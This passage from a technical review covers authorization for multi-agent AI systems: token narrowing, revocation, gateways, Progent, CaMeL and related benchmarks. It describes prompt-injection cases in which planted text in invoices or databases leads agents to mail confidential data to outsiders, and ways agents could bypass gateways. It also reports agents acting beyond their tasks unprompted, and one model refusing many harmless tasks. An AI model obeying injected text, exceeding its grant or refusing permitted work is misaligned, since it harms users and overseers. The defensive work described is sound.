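Asor names two competing individual drafts that the proposal is meant to converge with. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* reached version 01 on 15 June 2026, and *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents* reached version 03 on 19 July. A third draft, which reached version 01 on 30 July, sets out requirements for delegation between organisations. Internet-Drafts expire after six months, so the June version will expire in mid-December unless a newer one has replaced it. A company that adopts any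 of these formats now will probably have to change it later.

### What frameworks do by default

Popular agent frameworks currently provide little of this automatically. *Delegation Without Trust* evaluated four systems against eight requirements, including narrower authority at each delegation, short-lived credentials, and permission checks outside the model.

| System | Method | Cover by default |
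|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with scripted decisions in place of a model | None of the eight |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | None of the eight |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | None of the eight |
| MCP authorization, July 2026 | Read the specification | Partial, with no narrowing between agents |

MCP did better because its tokens are short-lived and work only at the service the server issued them for. The paper's two tables differ on whether MCP partly covers key rotation, revocation and audit, but both show that it doesn't cover narrowing authority.

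The result for LangGraph is the most direct because the researchers ran the software and saw a call outside the subagent's task succeed. It also agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's result. Reading the code of CrewAI and AutoGen gives good evidence that a feature is missing, but it doesn't show what happens in a company that has added its own controls. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, and all leave authorization to the developer.

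The paper also reports a simulation of 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised subagent that had received its parent's token could take all 8,100 actions every time. With a narrowed token from the researchers' own authorization service, it could take 1.5 on average.

The contrast follows largely from the set-up. The parent's token permitted everything in the environment, so a subagent with a copy could do everything. The narrowed tokens permitted only the subtask, so 1.5 is the average size of the subtasks in the simulation. The researchers acknowledge that the size of the difference depends on these choices. They put more weight on the subagent's reach staying the same when the environment grows. It does stay the same, but only if someone specifies every subtask exactly, which the simulation did automatically.

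The tests of the authorization service itself are more informative. The service rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and withstood 11 attacks on its design. As the researchers expected, it failed when an attacker could present the victim's identity, because the tokens are bound to that identity. These tests didn't involve a language model. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product that controls what agents may do, and they haven't released the service's code.

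Among coding agents, Claude Code's inherited permission rules and the shared tools in OpenAI's multi-agent beta both satisfy the subset rule, because neither default gives a subagent more authority than its parent has. But a subagent that only needs to read a test log may also be able to edit files if its parent can.

### Narrowing through a central service

Patil's SentinelAgent instead enforces the subset rule in a central service, which makes permission decisions without a language model. Agents can't narrow or sign tokens themselves, so the report agent would ask this service to start the checker. The service checks that the requested scope is a subset of the parent's and signs a new token. It also restricts the parent's list of permitted calls to those the child's scope needs.

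Two further checks apply while the subagent works. A proxy blocks any call that isn't on the list, and an output check blocks any result whose type isn't permitted. In Patil's example, a records agent at a benefits office is allowed to read records. When it tries to send data to an outside address, the proxy blocks the call. It then makes a permitted query but returns a demographic profile, which the output check blocks. The output check examines only the result's label, not its content, so a biased result with a permitted label would pass.

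A separate check on intent uses a small language model and a list of suspicious words to compare the subtask with the user's original request. Patil tested the checks on 150 attacks and 366 harmless cases:

| Checks in use | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| Intent, with an off-the-shelf model | 13.3% |
| Permitted calls | 86.7% |
| Output types | 13.3% |
| Permitted calls and output types | 100% |
| All three | 100% |

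No combination blocked a harmless case. The intent check did not improve the final score, although it stopped some attacks earlier, before the subagent received a token. Training the model on government examples raised its detection rate to 88.3% in a separate validation. In a stress test, however, the check caught only 3 of 23 attacks reworded to sound harmless.

Some task descriptions contain too little information for any check to work. One of Patil's examples is "Generate statistical summary of claim denial patterns", which could describe quality control or a search for ways to deny more claims. If the service has to infer a subagent's proper scope from such a description, it may grant the wrong scope, even if it enforces that scope perfectly.

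The perfect score is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against real attacks. Patil designed both the defence and the benchmark, and acknowledges building each attack category so that one of the checks could catch it. The subset rule stays on throughout the comparison, so the results don't show how many attacks narrowing prevents. A computer search through 2.7 million states found no violation of the rule, which supports the design but can't rule out a programming error in the service.

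A central service can refuse an unsuitable recipient, which a file store checking tokens offline may be unable to do. But agents can't delegate while the service is down, and an attacker who takes it over can issue any token. In Patil's simulation, two of three signing servers had to agree, and the system kept working when one failed. The central design is probably simpler for a company that has one authorization server and already trusts it. Offline tokens have a clearer advantage when a delegation chain crosses several organisations.

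### Deciding what a subagent needs

All of these designs enforce a limit that someone has already chosen, and that limit is often hard to choose before the work begins. For example, the checker might find that a figure depends on a late invoice from the previous quarter when its token covers only the current quarter. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind expect subagents to find often that they need more resources than they received, because precise budgets are hard to estimate in complex environments.

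They propose matching the grant to the risk. An agent could have standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse. For sensitive work, it would get access only when needed and only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. If a delegated task goes beyond its grant, the agent could halt and ask the person who started the chain for more authority. In the example, the checker would first ask the report agent for the old invoice. The report agent could issue a new token if its own grant covered the invoice. Otherwise, it would have to ask Alice.

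Tomašev and colleagues also suggest dividing a task until someone can verify the result of each part. They propose this for checking the work, but it should also make permissions easier to predict. "Compare this total with the ledger" needs one file, whereas "find anything misleading in the report" could need almost any file in the department. Some tasks can't be divided without losing what made them useful, and a checker that sees only one total can't notice that two departments have counted the same sale.

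The parent's model often chooses the subagent's scope. If an invoice has misled the report agent, the agent can ask for a checker with everything its own token allows. Asor correctly points out that prompt injection can't make a child exercise authority that its parent lacked, but this doesn't help when the parent itself has too much authority.

Tomašev and colleagues propose meta-permissions, which limit the permissions that an agent may grant to others, and an outside verifier for agents that can't judge whether a recipient is trustworthy. The company could apply this by setting a fixed maximum for each role. If M is the most that any checker may have, and R is what the report agent requests, the checker's authority is

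A(checker) = A(report agent) ∩ R ∩ M.

With M limited to reading finance files, the model can still choose a smaller scope for a particular check, but it can't create a checker that sends mail. The maximum is also easier to set than each task's exact scope, because someone sets it once for the role. Setting a maximum is the most useful of the proposals for ordinary companies, and it requires no new kind of token.

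Narrowing also leaves the parent's token valid. After the report agent creates the checker's narrower token, it still has its own broader one, just as it still has s₁ in the macaroon example. Asor addresses this by making tokens short-lived, binding them to their holders' keys and allowing early revocation. Binding helps if a token is copied, but not if a compromised checker can also reach the parent's key. The checker therefore needs to run in a separate process or on a separate machine, without access to the parent's credentials.

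Narrow grants can make agents less useful. The checker that asked for 20,000 rows was allowed only 5,000. If the ledger has 12,000, it can check fewer than half of them with one request, and it might report that it found no errors without saying that it checked only part of the ledger. The program should tell the checker its limits and require it to report how much it examined. Patil also warns that lists of permitted calls need updating whenever a service changes, and that a strict list of output types can block valid results.

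People who get frequent requests for more access may also start approving them by habit, which Tomašev and colleagues call alarm fatigue. They recommend letting low-risk work continue and requiring a person's attention or a written justification only when the stakes or the uncertainty are higher. Their paper proposes this without an experiment, so it doesn't establish where that threshold should be. In Patil's test, no harmless case was blocked, but the same person wrote the cases and the permissions. Neither paper measures how often a narrow grant would interrupt ordinary work.

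The company could let Alice's checker read all of this year's finance files instead of just one ledger, which would avoid most interruptions. The added risk is modest as long as the checker can't write or send anything and the report agent can email only the chief financial officer. Each correction to the ledger should require a separate permission request, because a wrong correction could spread to other reports before anyone noticed.

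## Ending authority through expiry and revocation

The checking subagent should lose access to the finance files when the report is finished, but a narrow token doesn't guarantee this. If the token expires at 11:00 and the report goes out at 10:20, the subagent can keep reading for another 40 minutes. Authority can end for several reasons, and the file store may not receive word of them:

| Event | Where it is known first | When the file store stops accepting the token |
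|---|---|---|
| The token expires | At every service, from the time in the token | At that time |
| Alice or an administrator revokes the grant | Authorization server | At the next request if the file store looks tokens up, otherwise at expiry |
| The task finishes | The agent's program | At expiry, unless the program has the token revoked |
| Alice leaves or loses a permission | The company's identity provider or the file owner | At the next request if the file store checks her current permissions, otherwise at expiry |
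| The report agent stops | The software running it | At expiry, and the checker's separate token may still work |

A token can also expire too early. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent whose token expires mid-task may get a new one without anyone reconsidering what the token is for. They want systems to track the state of the task as well as the time, because a call that is valid at the first step may be invalid at the fiftieth.

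### The longest remaining access

The simplest way to retire an agent is to stop issuing credentials to it. In Carleton's design for agent platforms, the platform stops signing the short statements, or assertions, that the agent exchanges for access tokens. An assertion lasts five minutes in the draft's example, which gives no lifetime for access tokens, so suppose they last ten. In the worst case:

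1. The platform signs an assertion at 10:00, and the company retires the agent a moment later.
2. Just before 10:05, the agent presents the assertion and receives an access token.
3. The access token works until just before 10:15.

If a is the assertion's lifetime and t the access token's, the agent keeps access for at most

a + t = 5 + 10 = 15 minutes.

Other arrangements change the sum:

| Arrangement | Longest remaining access |
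|---|---|
| As above | 15 minutes |
| The agent also receives a 30-day refresh token | 30 days and 15 minutes |
| The agent exchanges its expiring token for a new ten-minute one | 25 minutes |
| Someone tells the authorization server at once, but the service checks tokens offline | 10 minutes |
| Someone tells the authorization server at once, and the service looks up the token at every request | Almost none |

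Carleton's draft forbids refresh tokens. An authorization server can also prevent the 25-minute case by giving the new token the old one's expiry time. The last two arrangements depend on somebody contacting the authorization server, and Carleton says there is no signal yet for notifying it that an agent has retired permanently.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revocation as extremely hard or impossible when the receiving service checks tokens entirely offline. Looking up each token online solves this problem but adds a network request to every transaction. If the service also checks every parent token, revoking one token invalidates all the tokens derived from it, but the delay grows with the length of the chain.

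### What shorter lifetimes cost

An agent that works for eight hours with two services needs 96 ten-minute tokens, or 960 one-minute tokens. If the authorization server is down for 15 minutes, an agent with ten-minute tokens must stop, perhaps halfway through a set of corrections. Without a refresh token, an agent working for Alice may have to send her back to the login page for each new token, which is impossible if she has gone home. Surapani and colleagues warn that asking people for approval too often leads them to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions.

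For long tasks, a reasonable compromise is a refresh token that expires when the task ends and works only with the agent's key. If the authorization server checks Alice's current permissions at every refresh, the agent loses access within one access-token lifetime after she leaves.

Time is also a poor measure of risk for a fast program. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, multiplies the token's lifetime by the agent's call rate to get the number of calls possible after revocation. Parakhin, who works at the identity company Okta, simulated an agent making 100 calls per time step:

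| Method | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|
| Wait for a token to expire after 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Check the token's status every 23 steps | 2,400 |
| Send a revocation that takes 5 steps to arrive | 500 |
| Require a new check after every 50 calls | 50 |

These results match Parakhin's formulas exactly because the simulated agent worked at a constant rate, so they illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence from real systems. The call limit's advantage also disappears at low speeds. In a simulated bank with slower agents, the call limit allowed 32.3 unauthorized calls on average, compared with 29.9 under ordinary expiry.

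*Identity Management for Agentic AI* also recommends limiting the number of calls, because the limit holds even if revocation is late. In Parakhin's model, a limit of 50 calls requires a new check for 2% of calls, and a limit of 10 requires one for 10%. But Parakhin acknowledges that limiting the number of calls doesn't limit the harm each one can do. For example, the report agent could mail the ledger to the wrong person in a single call.

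### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

A breach in 2025 showed how much damage long-lived delegated tokens can cause. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, owned Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, and Drift stored the OAuth tokens for these connections. Notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, together with accounts from Google and one of the victims, give this sequence:

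- From March to June, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded code. The attacker later entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services and took customers' OAuth tokens.
- From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts.
- On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, according to Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*.
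- On 23 August, the two companies told Cloudflare that it was among the victims.
- On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The attacker stole the tokens from an integration, and the chat agent did not choose to misuse them. An ordinary program that stored the same tokens would have exposed its customers in the same way.

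Shorter-lived access tokens alone would not have prevented the theft. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the attacker exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes with a single bulk job, so a ten-minute token would have lasted long enough. A limit of 50 calls might not have stopped the job either. Narrower access to the support cases would have reduced the loss. Cloudflare also recommends restricting integrations to known network addresses, which would have made the copied tokens harder to use elsewhere.

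Revocation was also incomplete. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves at each outside service. The stolen support cases also contained other credentials that customers had pasted in, and revoking Drift's tokens did not disable them. Cloudflare started looking for such credentials only after it learned of the breach. It found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, though it had found no suspicious use of them.

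### Sending revocations to other services

OAuth's standard revocation request revokes one specified token at the authorization server. Global Token Revocation, a draft cited in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), would let a company's identity provider request that an authorization server revoke all of a user's tokens at once. Services that check tokens offline still need to be notified of the revocation.

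One way to revoke a token before it expires is to use a status list. The issuer gives each token a position in a published list and changes the value there when it revokes the token. The file store downloads the list every few minutes and checks the position named in the token. With one bit per token, a list for a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes before compression. If the file store downloads the list every two minutes, a revoked token works for about two minutes at most after revocation, even if its expiry time is later. This works well for services that handle many tokens, but the file store needs a rule for whether to refuse every token or rely on an old list when a download fails.

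The other way is to send a message when something changes. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how services exchange such messages, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events they can report, such as the end of a session. If Alice leaves the company, its identity provider can notify the online accounting service within seconds. The accounting service then has to find the agents that were acting for her. This is easy if each token names both Alice and the agent, but a message about Alice won't identify an agent that used a shared account.

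*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes using these signals to destroy the agent's keys. Its access tokens work only with a key in secure hardware, so once the key is gone, the agent can't use them even at a service that hasn't received the signal. This is a strong design for an agent on equipment the company controls. Destroying the agent's keys doesn't end the authority of a subagent that has its own key, unless the signal reaches that key too. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation down a chain of offline tokens "largely unsolved."

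### Cutting one delegation

Revoking everything below an agent can also go too far. Suppose Alice has delegated to the report agent and Bob has delegated to an invoice agent, and both agents use the same checker. If the report agent withdraws its delegation to the checker, the checker should stop working for Alice but continue working for Bob.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define a rule for this. They treat delegations as edges in a graph G whose starting points, or roots, are trusted parties such as Alice and Bob. Let reach(G) be all the agents that a chain of valid delegations connects to a root. Revoking edge e removes authority from

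T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

which contains the agents that were reachable before the cut and aren't afterwards. When the report agent's edge to the checker goes, the checker is still reachable from Bob, so T is empty. A "tree cascade", which revokes the child and everything below it, would stop the checker. A company that revokes only within its own systems can make the opposite mistake and miss a subagent at another company whose authority depended entirely on the edge.

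The effects of several revocations must be calculated together. If the report agent and the invoice agent both withdraw, removing either edge alone leaves the checker connected, so a system that evaluates each removal separately against the original graph revokes nothing. In random graphs, combining separate results this way missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

The main test ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one parent. The researchers then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of single edges:

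| Rule | Exactly right | Shared agents kept, of 320 |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 100% | 320 |
| Tree cascade | 35.7% | 0 |
| Revocation within one organisation | 49.0% | not reported |

VERA scored perfectly because its own rule defined the correct answers. The 320 cases also include repeated runs of the same workflows. The results are more useful as evidence that simpler rules often give a different answer when agents are shared. VERA also rejected all 500 revocations from unauthorized signers and all 260 attempts to hide a surviving delegation. Checking a proof for 2,000 agents took about 0.46 seconds, which is acceptable because a service does this when a revocation arrives, not at every call.

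VERA leaves out how revocations reach the services, so a correct calculation can still arrive late. It also assumes that one surviving path is enough. If the checker needs approval from both Alice and her employer, losing either should end its authority, but under this rule the checker would keep it.

Keeping the checker running creates another risk. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, warn that a shared agent could keep using the withdrawn authority while appearing to act under the authority that remains. They require an explicit switch to the remaining grant. The checker would have to drop Alice's token and her unfinished work, and use only Bob's grant from then on.

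### Work that continues after authority ends

Subagents can keep running after their orchestrator stops. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, calls these subagents orphaned instances. It recommends that an orchestrator pass its shutdown on to every subagent, and that each subagent have a maximum lifespan in case the shutdown signal fails. It also recommends that the platform limit how many subagents can run and how many resources they can use.

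The framework also requires a permission change during a long task to interrupt the agents, which a check at the start can't do. Interruption helps even where the file store checks every request. If Alice loses access to the finance files at noon, the file store can refuse further reads, but the report agent can still finish the report from figures it already has and mail it unless it is interrupted. If a task changes records, the company also needs a way to repair half-finished work without giving the agent its authority back.

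Current software makes reliable interruption difficult. *Airlock* (2026) reports that Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, lets an operator cancel one task at a time, "but success is not guaranteed." CrewAI has time and iteration limits but no command to stop or cancel. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks and found that actions from cancelled or timed-out runs could still take effect after the stop.

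A heartbeat can end a subagent's authority without a shutdown message. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that require regular proof that the parent is still running. If the report agent crashes, the proofs stop and the checker's credential soon becomes invalid. But a brief network failure can also interrupt the proofs and stop a healthy subagent.

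Queued work needs a check just before it runs. Suppose Alice approves the report at 16:00, the agent schedules it to be emailed at 18:00, and she withdraws her approval at 17:00 after finding an error. Revoking the agent's token wouldn't cancel the queued message. Zhou and Zhang add that a changed contact can invalidate a queued message. If the mail server's confirmation gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the message went out, and resending it may deliver it twice.

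Zhu and Wang's solution is to put a barrier where the action takes effect:

1. The company records that Alice's current grant has ended, and issues no new credentials under it.
2. The mail server and every other service involved start refusing actions that rely on that grant, including queued ones.
3. Each service reports what it had already accepted, what is still waiting, and what it passed to other services.
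4. A separate program compares the reports. It confirms that the authority has ended only if every service has responded and every transfer is accounted for. Missing evidence gives the result "indeterminate", however long the company waits.

In their tests, a late action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that ended the grant without putting up barriers. The two runs that ended the grant and put up barriers blocked it. The suite had 17 cases and involved no outside providers, so it supports the logic of the design but not its use across real companies. A service that can't refuse old actions or report on them can never contribute to a positive result. For a single scheduled email, the company could hold the message in its own queue and check Alice's approval again at 18:00.

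Data that an agent has already read is the hardest to deal with, because it remains after the credential ends. The company can label each saved copy with the grant that allowed it, and delete the copies from conversations, long-term memory and subagents when that grant ends. But it can't take back figures in a report that the chief financial officer has already received.

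## Checking each action against the task

A valid token shows that the report agent may send mail, but not that a particular message belongs to Alice's task.

Agents go beyond their tasks even when nobody attacks them. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites another benchmark, AuthorizationBench, in which agents acted without authorization in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection.

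### What the enforcement point checks

An enforcement point is a component outside the model that permits or refuses each action the model requests. It is often a gateway between the agent and its tools. Surapani and colleagues list what it needs for each call: the chain of principals, the operation, its target and arguments, the delegated scope, the time, and evidence of where the content behind the call came from. Two calls by the report agent might look like this:

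| | Permitted call | Refused call |
|---|---|---|
| Principal chain | Alice, report agent | Alice, report agent |
| Operation and target | Send mail through the company's server | Send mail through the company's server |
| Recipient | Chief financial officer | Junior colleague |
| Attachment | Quarterly report | Ledger |
| Task grant | The report to the chief financial officer, until 11:00 | The report to the chief financial officer, until 11:00 |
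| Time | 10:20 | 10:15 |
| Origin of the address | Company directory | Text in an invoice |

A check on the two accounts would allow both messages. The gateway blocks the one to the colleague because the grant covers neither the recipient nor the attachment. Even if the grant had allowed mail to anyone in the company, there would still be a reason not to send the message, because the address came from an invoice, and an invoice can't authorize sending the ledger to anyone.

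The check works only if every action passes through it. An agent that can run shell commands might bypass it by contacting the mail server directly. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that prevent such bypasses at a lower level, by intercepting a browser's web requests or confining the processes that run MCP servers. Another system, ZTAC, identifies the actual file before the decision and confirms that the operation reaches that same file when it runs. Otherwise, someone could swap the report for the ledger after the gateway had approved the attachment.

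### Rules on tools and arguments

The simplest enforcement point compares each call with a list of rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system whose rules cover both the tool and its arguments. For Alice's task, they might be:

```
allow read_file when path matches "/finance/q3/.*"
allow send_mail when to == "cfo@company.example"
                 and attachment == "q3-report.pdf"
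```

Progent then works as follows:

1. A model writes the initial rules from Alice's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any files.
2. When the agent requests a call, ordinary code applies any "forbid" rules first and then the "allow" rules. It refuses a call that no rule allows and tells the agent why, so that the agent can continue with the task.
3. After each call, a model decides whether the rules may need to change. It doesn't receive the call's result at this stage, so text in the result can't influence the decision.
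4. If a change may be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes new rules.
5. A solver, which is a program that tests logical conditions, looks for any call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would refuse. If it finds none, the new rules take effect. Otherwise someone has to approve them.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

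A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An invoice may lead the model to propose a rule that allows mail to the junior colleague, but the solver will detect that the new rule expands what was allowed. The protection is weaker if the initial rules allow mail to any address. A forged directory entry could then lead the model to narrow the rule to the attacker's address, and the change would need no approval because the old rules already allowed mail to that address.

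Companies can add permanent rules that take priority over the task's rules. This is useful for prohibitions but risky for permissions. For example, if a company permanently allows the agent to read any file, a task rule that limits it to finance files has no effect.

In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. GPT-4o is old, but Progent also lowered the AgentDojo rate for Claude Sonnet 4, a more resistant model, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

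Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks as before, but *Bounded Agents* reports lower completion rates. Using an earlier version of Progent with handwritten rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks during attacks. Without protection, the same model completed 68.8% and 96.2% in that paper's own set-up. The two set-ups differ somewhat, but a drop of eight or nine percentage points seems more realistic than none.

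Rules on arguments can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as one that puts a false figure in the report.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions in the first place. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it divides the work between two models. A planning model reads Alice's request and writes a short program, which might be:

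```
ledger = read_file("/finance/q3/ledger")
report = reader_model("Total revenue by department", ledger)
send_mail(to="cfo@company.example", body=report)
```

The planning model never reads the ledger. The reader model does, but it has no tools and can only return a value. So an instruction hidden in the ledger can change the report's text but can't add another email.

The software that runs the program also labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels. If the program took the recipient's address from an invoice, the policy could block the message.

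In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that this protection can fail when one agent delegates to another, even if each agent uses CaMeL. They asked a team of agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The main agent's program pasted the database text into its request to a notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as the user's words and included the email to the outsider in its plan.

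Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request to a subagent into a message and variables. The subagent's planning model reads the message, which contains instructions, but can't read the variables, which contain data. The software rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. This should also block the subagent attack by He and colleagues, but the tests didn't include coding agents.

For each of five models, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on a version of AgentDojo with several agents:

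| Model | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | With multi-CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed, unprotected | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

The average attack rate was 12.9% without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The task figures for Fable 5 leave out 52 of the 97 tasks, which it refused to do although they were harmless.

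According to the paper, multi-CaMeL lowers scores only modestly more than ordinary CaMeL does. But the total drop is large for every model except Fable 5. GPT-5.5 lost about 21 points with no measurable gain in security, because none of the benchmark's attacks worked on it even without the defense. The attack by He and colleagues, though, succeeded against GPT-5.5 every time. Most of the failed tasks needed a step that became apparent only after the agent had read something, and a program written in advance can't add such a step.

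These tests also ran without any policies on data. Untrusted text could not add an email to the program, but it could still supply the address for an email already in it.

Policies that prevent this also reduce how many tasks the agent completes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Turning on its policies cut the share of completed runs from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. Some of these tasks require the agent to pay a bill using details from a file, which the policies forbid.

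Their own agent, RANDORI, can mark a specific piece of untrusted data as acceptable for a specific use, but only while writing the program, before it reads any untrusted data. It first tests the program in a simulated environment so that it can correct mistakes without touching the real account. It completed between 64.6% and 75% of runs, depending on the model, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. The completion rates are rough because there were only 16 tasks, but they suggest that explicit exceptions recover much of the task completion lost under strict policies.

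Both successful attacks involved the same task. The user told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. When RANDORI allows no exceptions, it blocks this attack, but it also can't do the task for an honest user. If a user delegates a decision to a document, tracking the document's origin can't establish whether its contents are true.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks that falsified data succeeded 49.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and still succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its policies on. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, even without protection.

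The tracking can also have errors. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL fails to label a variable as secret when the program skips a step that would have changed it. Suppose a program starts with the note "profit above target" and changes it only if the secret profit figure is too low. An unchanged note then reveals that the profit wasn't too low, but CaMeL still treats the note as public. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. RANDORI runs on software with a machine-checked proof that rules out such leaks, although the proof depends on developers labelling the sources correctly.

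### Limits that depend on earlier actions

Suppose Alice's company also lets the report agent send payment reminders to suppliers. The agent is allowed to read the ledger and to write to an outside address, so it can send the ledger to a supplier without exceeding either permission.

*Bounded Agents* prevents this by keeping a record of what the agent has done. The company lists pairs of actions that must not occur in the same session, such as reading confidential data and sending mail outside the company. The gateway records that the agent has read the ledger, so when the agent then tries to send a reminder, the gateway finds the prohibited pair and refuses to send it.

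Some leaks take more steps. The agent could read the ledger, copy it into a harmless-looking file and send that file to a colleague. For these cases, the company can prohibit an ordered sequence of three or more actions.

The gateway allows a call only if all six of these conditions hold:

1. The caller is an identified member of the delegation chain.
2. The action is within its scope, doesn't complete a prohibited combination and stays within budgets such as the number of irreversible actions.
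3. The request belongs to this task and wasn't copied from another.
4. A high-impact action has a valid approval.
5. The gateway can record the action.
6. The action fits the purpose that the user declared at the start.

When an agent delegates, the subagent's scope combines the parent's limits with those of its own role. If R is the permitted resources, A the permitted actions, D the permitted kinds of data and X the prohibited combinations, the result is

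(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

Permissions can only shrink and prohibitions can only accumulate along the chain. The session's history covers the whole chain, so the report agent can't avoid the rule by having the checking subagent read the ledger. The gateway must decide on requests one at a time. Otherwise, two agents could each perform half of a prohibited pair of actions at the same moment.

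The main security test inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results didn't depend on whether a model resisted the attack. On AgentDojo, attempts to send data out succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without protection, depending on the type of task, and never with it. Protection cut the success rate from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that deleted things, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that changed things, such as calendar entries or scheduled payments. Each check took less than a millisecond.

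The agent completed 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks when the system refused every action that needed approval, and 8.6 points fewer when a simulated person approved those actions.

The paper proves that no permitted sequence can cause a prohibited outcome if the list contains, for each such outcome, at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing.

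The list also restricts actions by type, without checking details such as the recipient. If Alice's task is to send the report to an outside auditor, her declared purpose can lift the ban on reading and then sending outside, so the pair rule no longer stops the agent from sending the ledger to a different outsider. A rule on the recipient's address, as in Progent, would stop that, so the two designs work better together than alone. Neither would connect a read in one session with an email in the next, because *Bounded Agents* starts a new history for each session.

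### Who writes the rules

An administrator knows which outcomes would hurt the company and can prohibit them once for everyone. In *Bounded Agents*, three to nine prohibited pairs and at most eight longer sequences were enough for each area tested. But an administrator can't anticipate that Alice's report goes to the chief financial officer this quarter and to an auditor the next.

Alice knows this, but she is unlikely to write a rule for every request. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that let users state reusable preferences, such as which consequences the agent may cause, must ask about or must avoid. One such system, Janus, applies the fixed rules first and passes the remaining calls to an assistant that can ask the user.

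A model can write rules for each task, as Progent's does. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) likewise derives permissions from the request and prompts the user about any call outside them. How often the rules are wrong depends on what the model has to write. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that translated written policies into code in a single attempt. The model got 62.5% of the prohibitions wrong and left out the condition in 60% of the rules that depended on who owned something. In one typical error, a rule for "the assigned nurse" gave access to every nurse. The code often passed syntax checks, so an administrator might not notice the errors.

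These were general policies for organisations, which are probably harder than a rule for one report, but the same kind of mistake could still broaden "Alice's quarterly report" to "any finance report". *SkillScope* (2026) addressed an easier problem, judging whether a specific action exceeded a specific task. About 93% of the actions it flagged were excessive, and it found about 93% of the excessive ones. That is accurate enough to help a reviewer, but if an agent made thousands of calls, some excessive ones would still get through.

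Under Progent, a missing rule blocks useful work because the system refuses any action that no rule allows. A rule that is too broad gives the agent extra access, which may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. Progent's initial rules, which the model wrote before reading anything untrusted, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5% on their own. Deriving rules from the request alone therefore seems worthwhile even with an imperfect model, provided the company's own prohibitions still apply.

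### Approval in the middle of a task

Suppose the agent finds that the report needs staffing costs from the HR files. Alice and the agent can both read those files, but her task doesn't include them. If she approves, she creates new authority for the task. With a as the approved action, the task grant T becomes

T′ = T ∪ {a},

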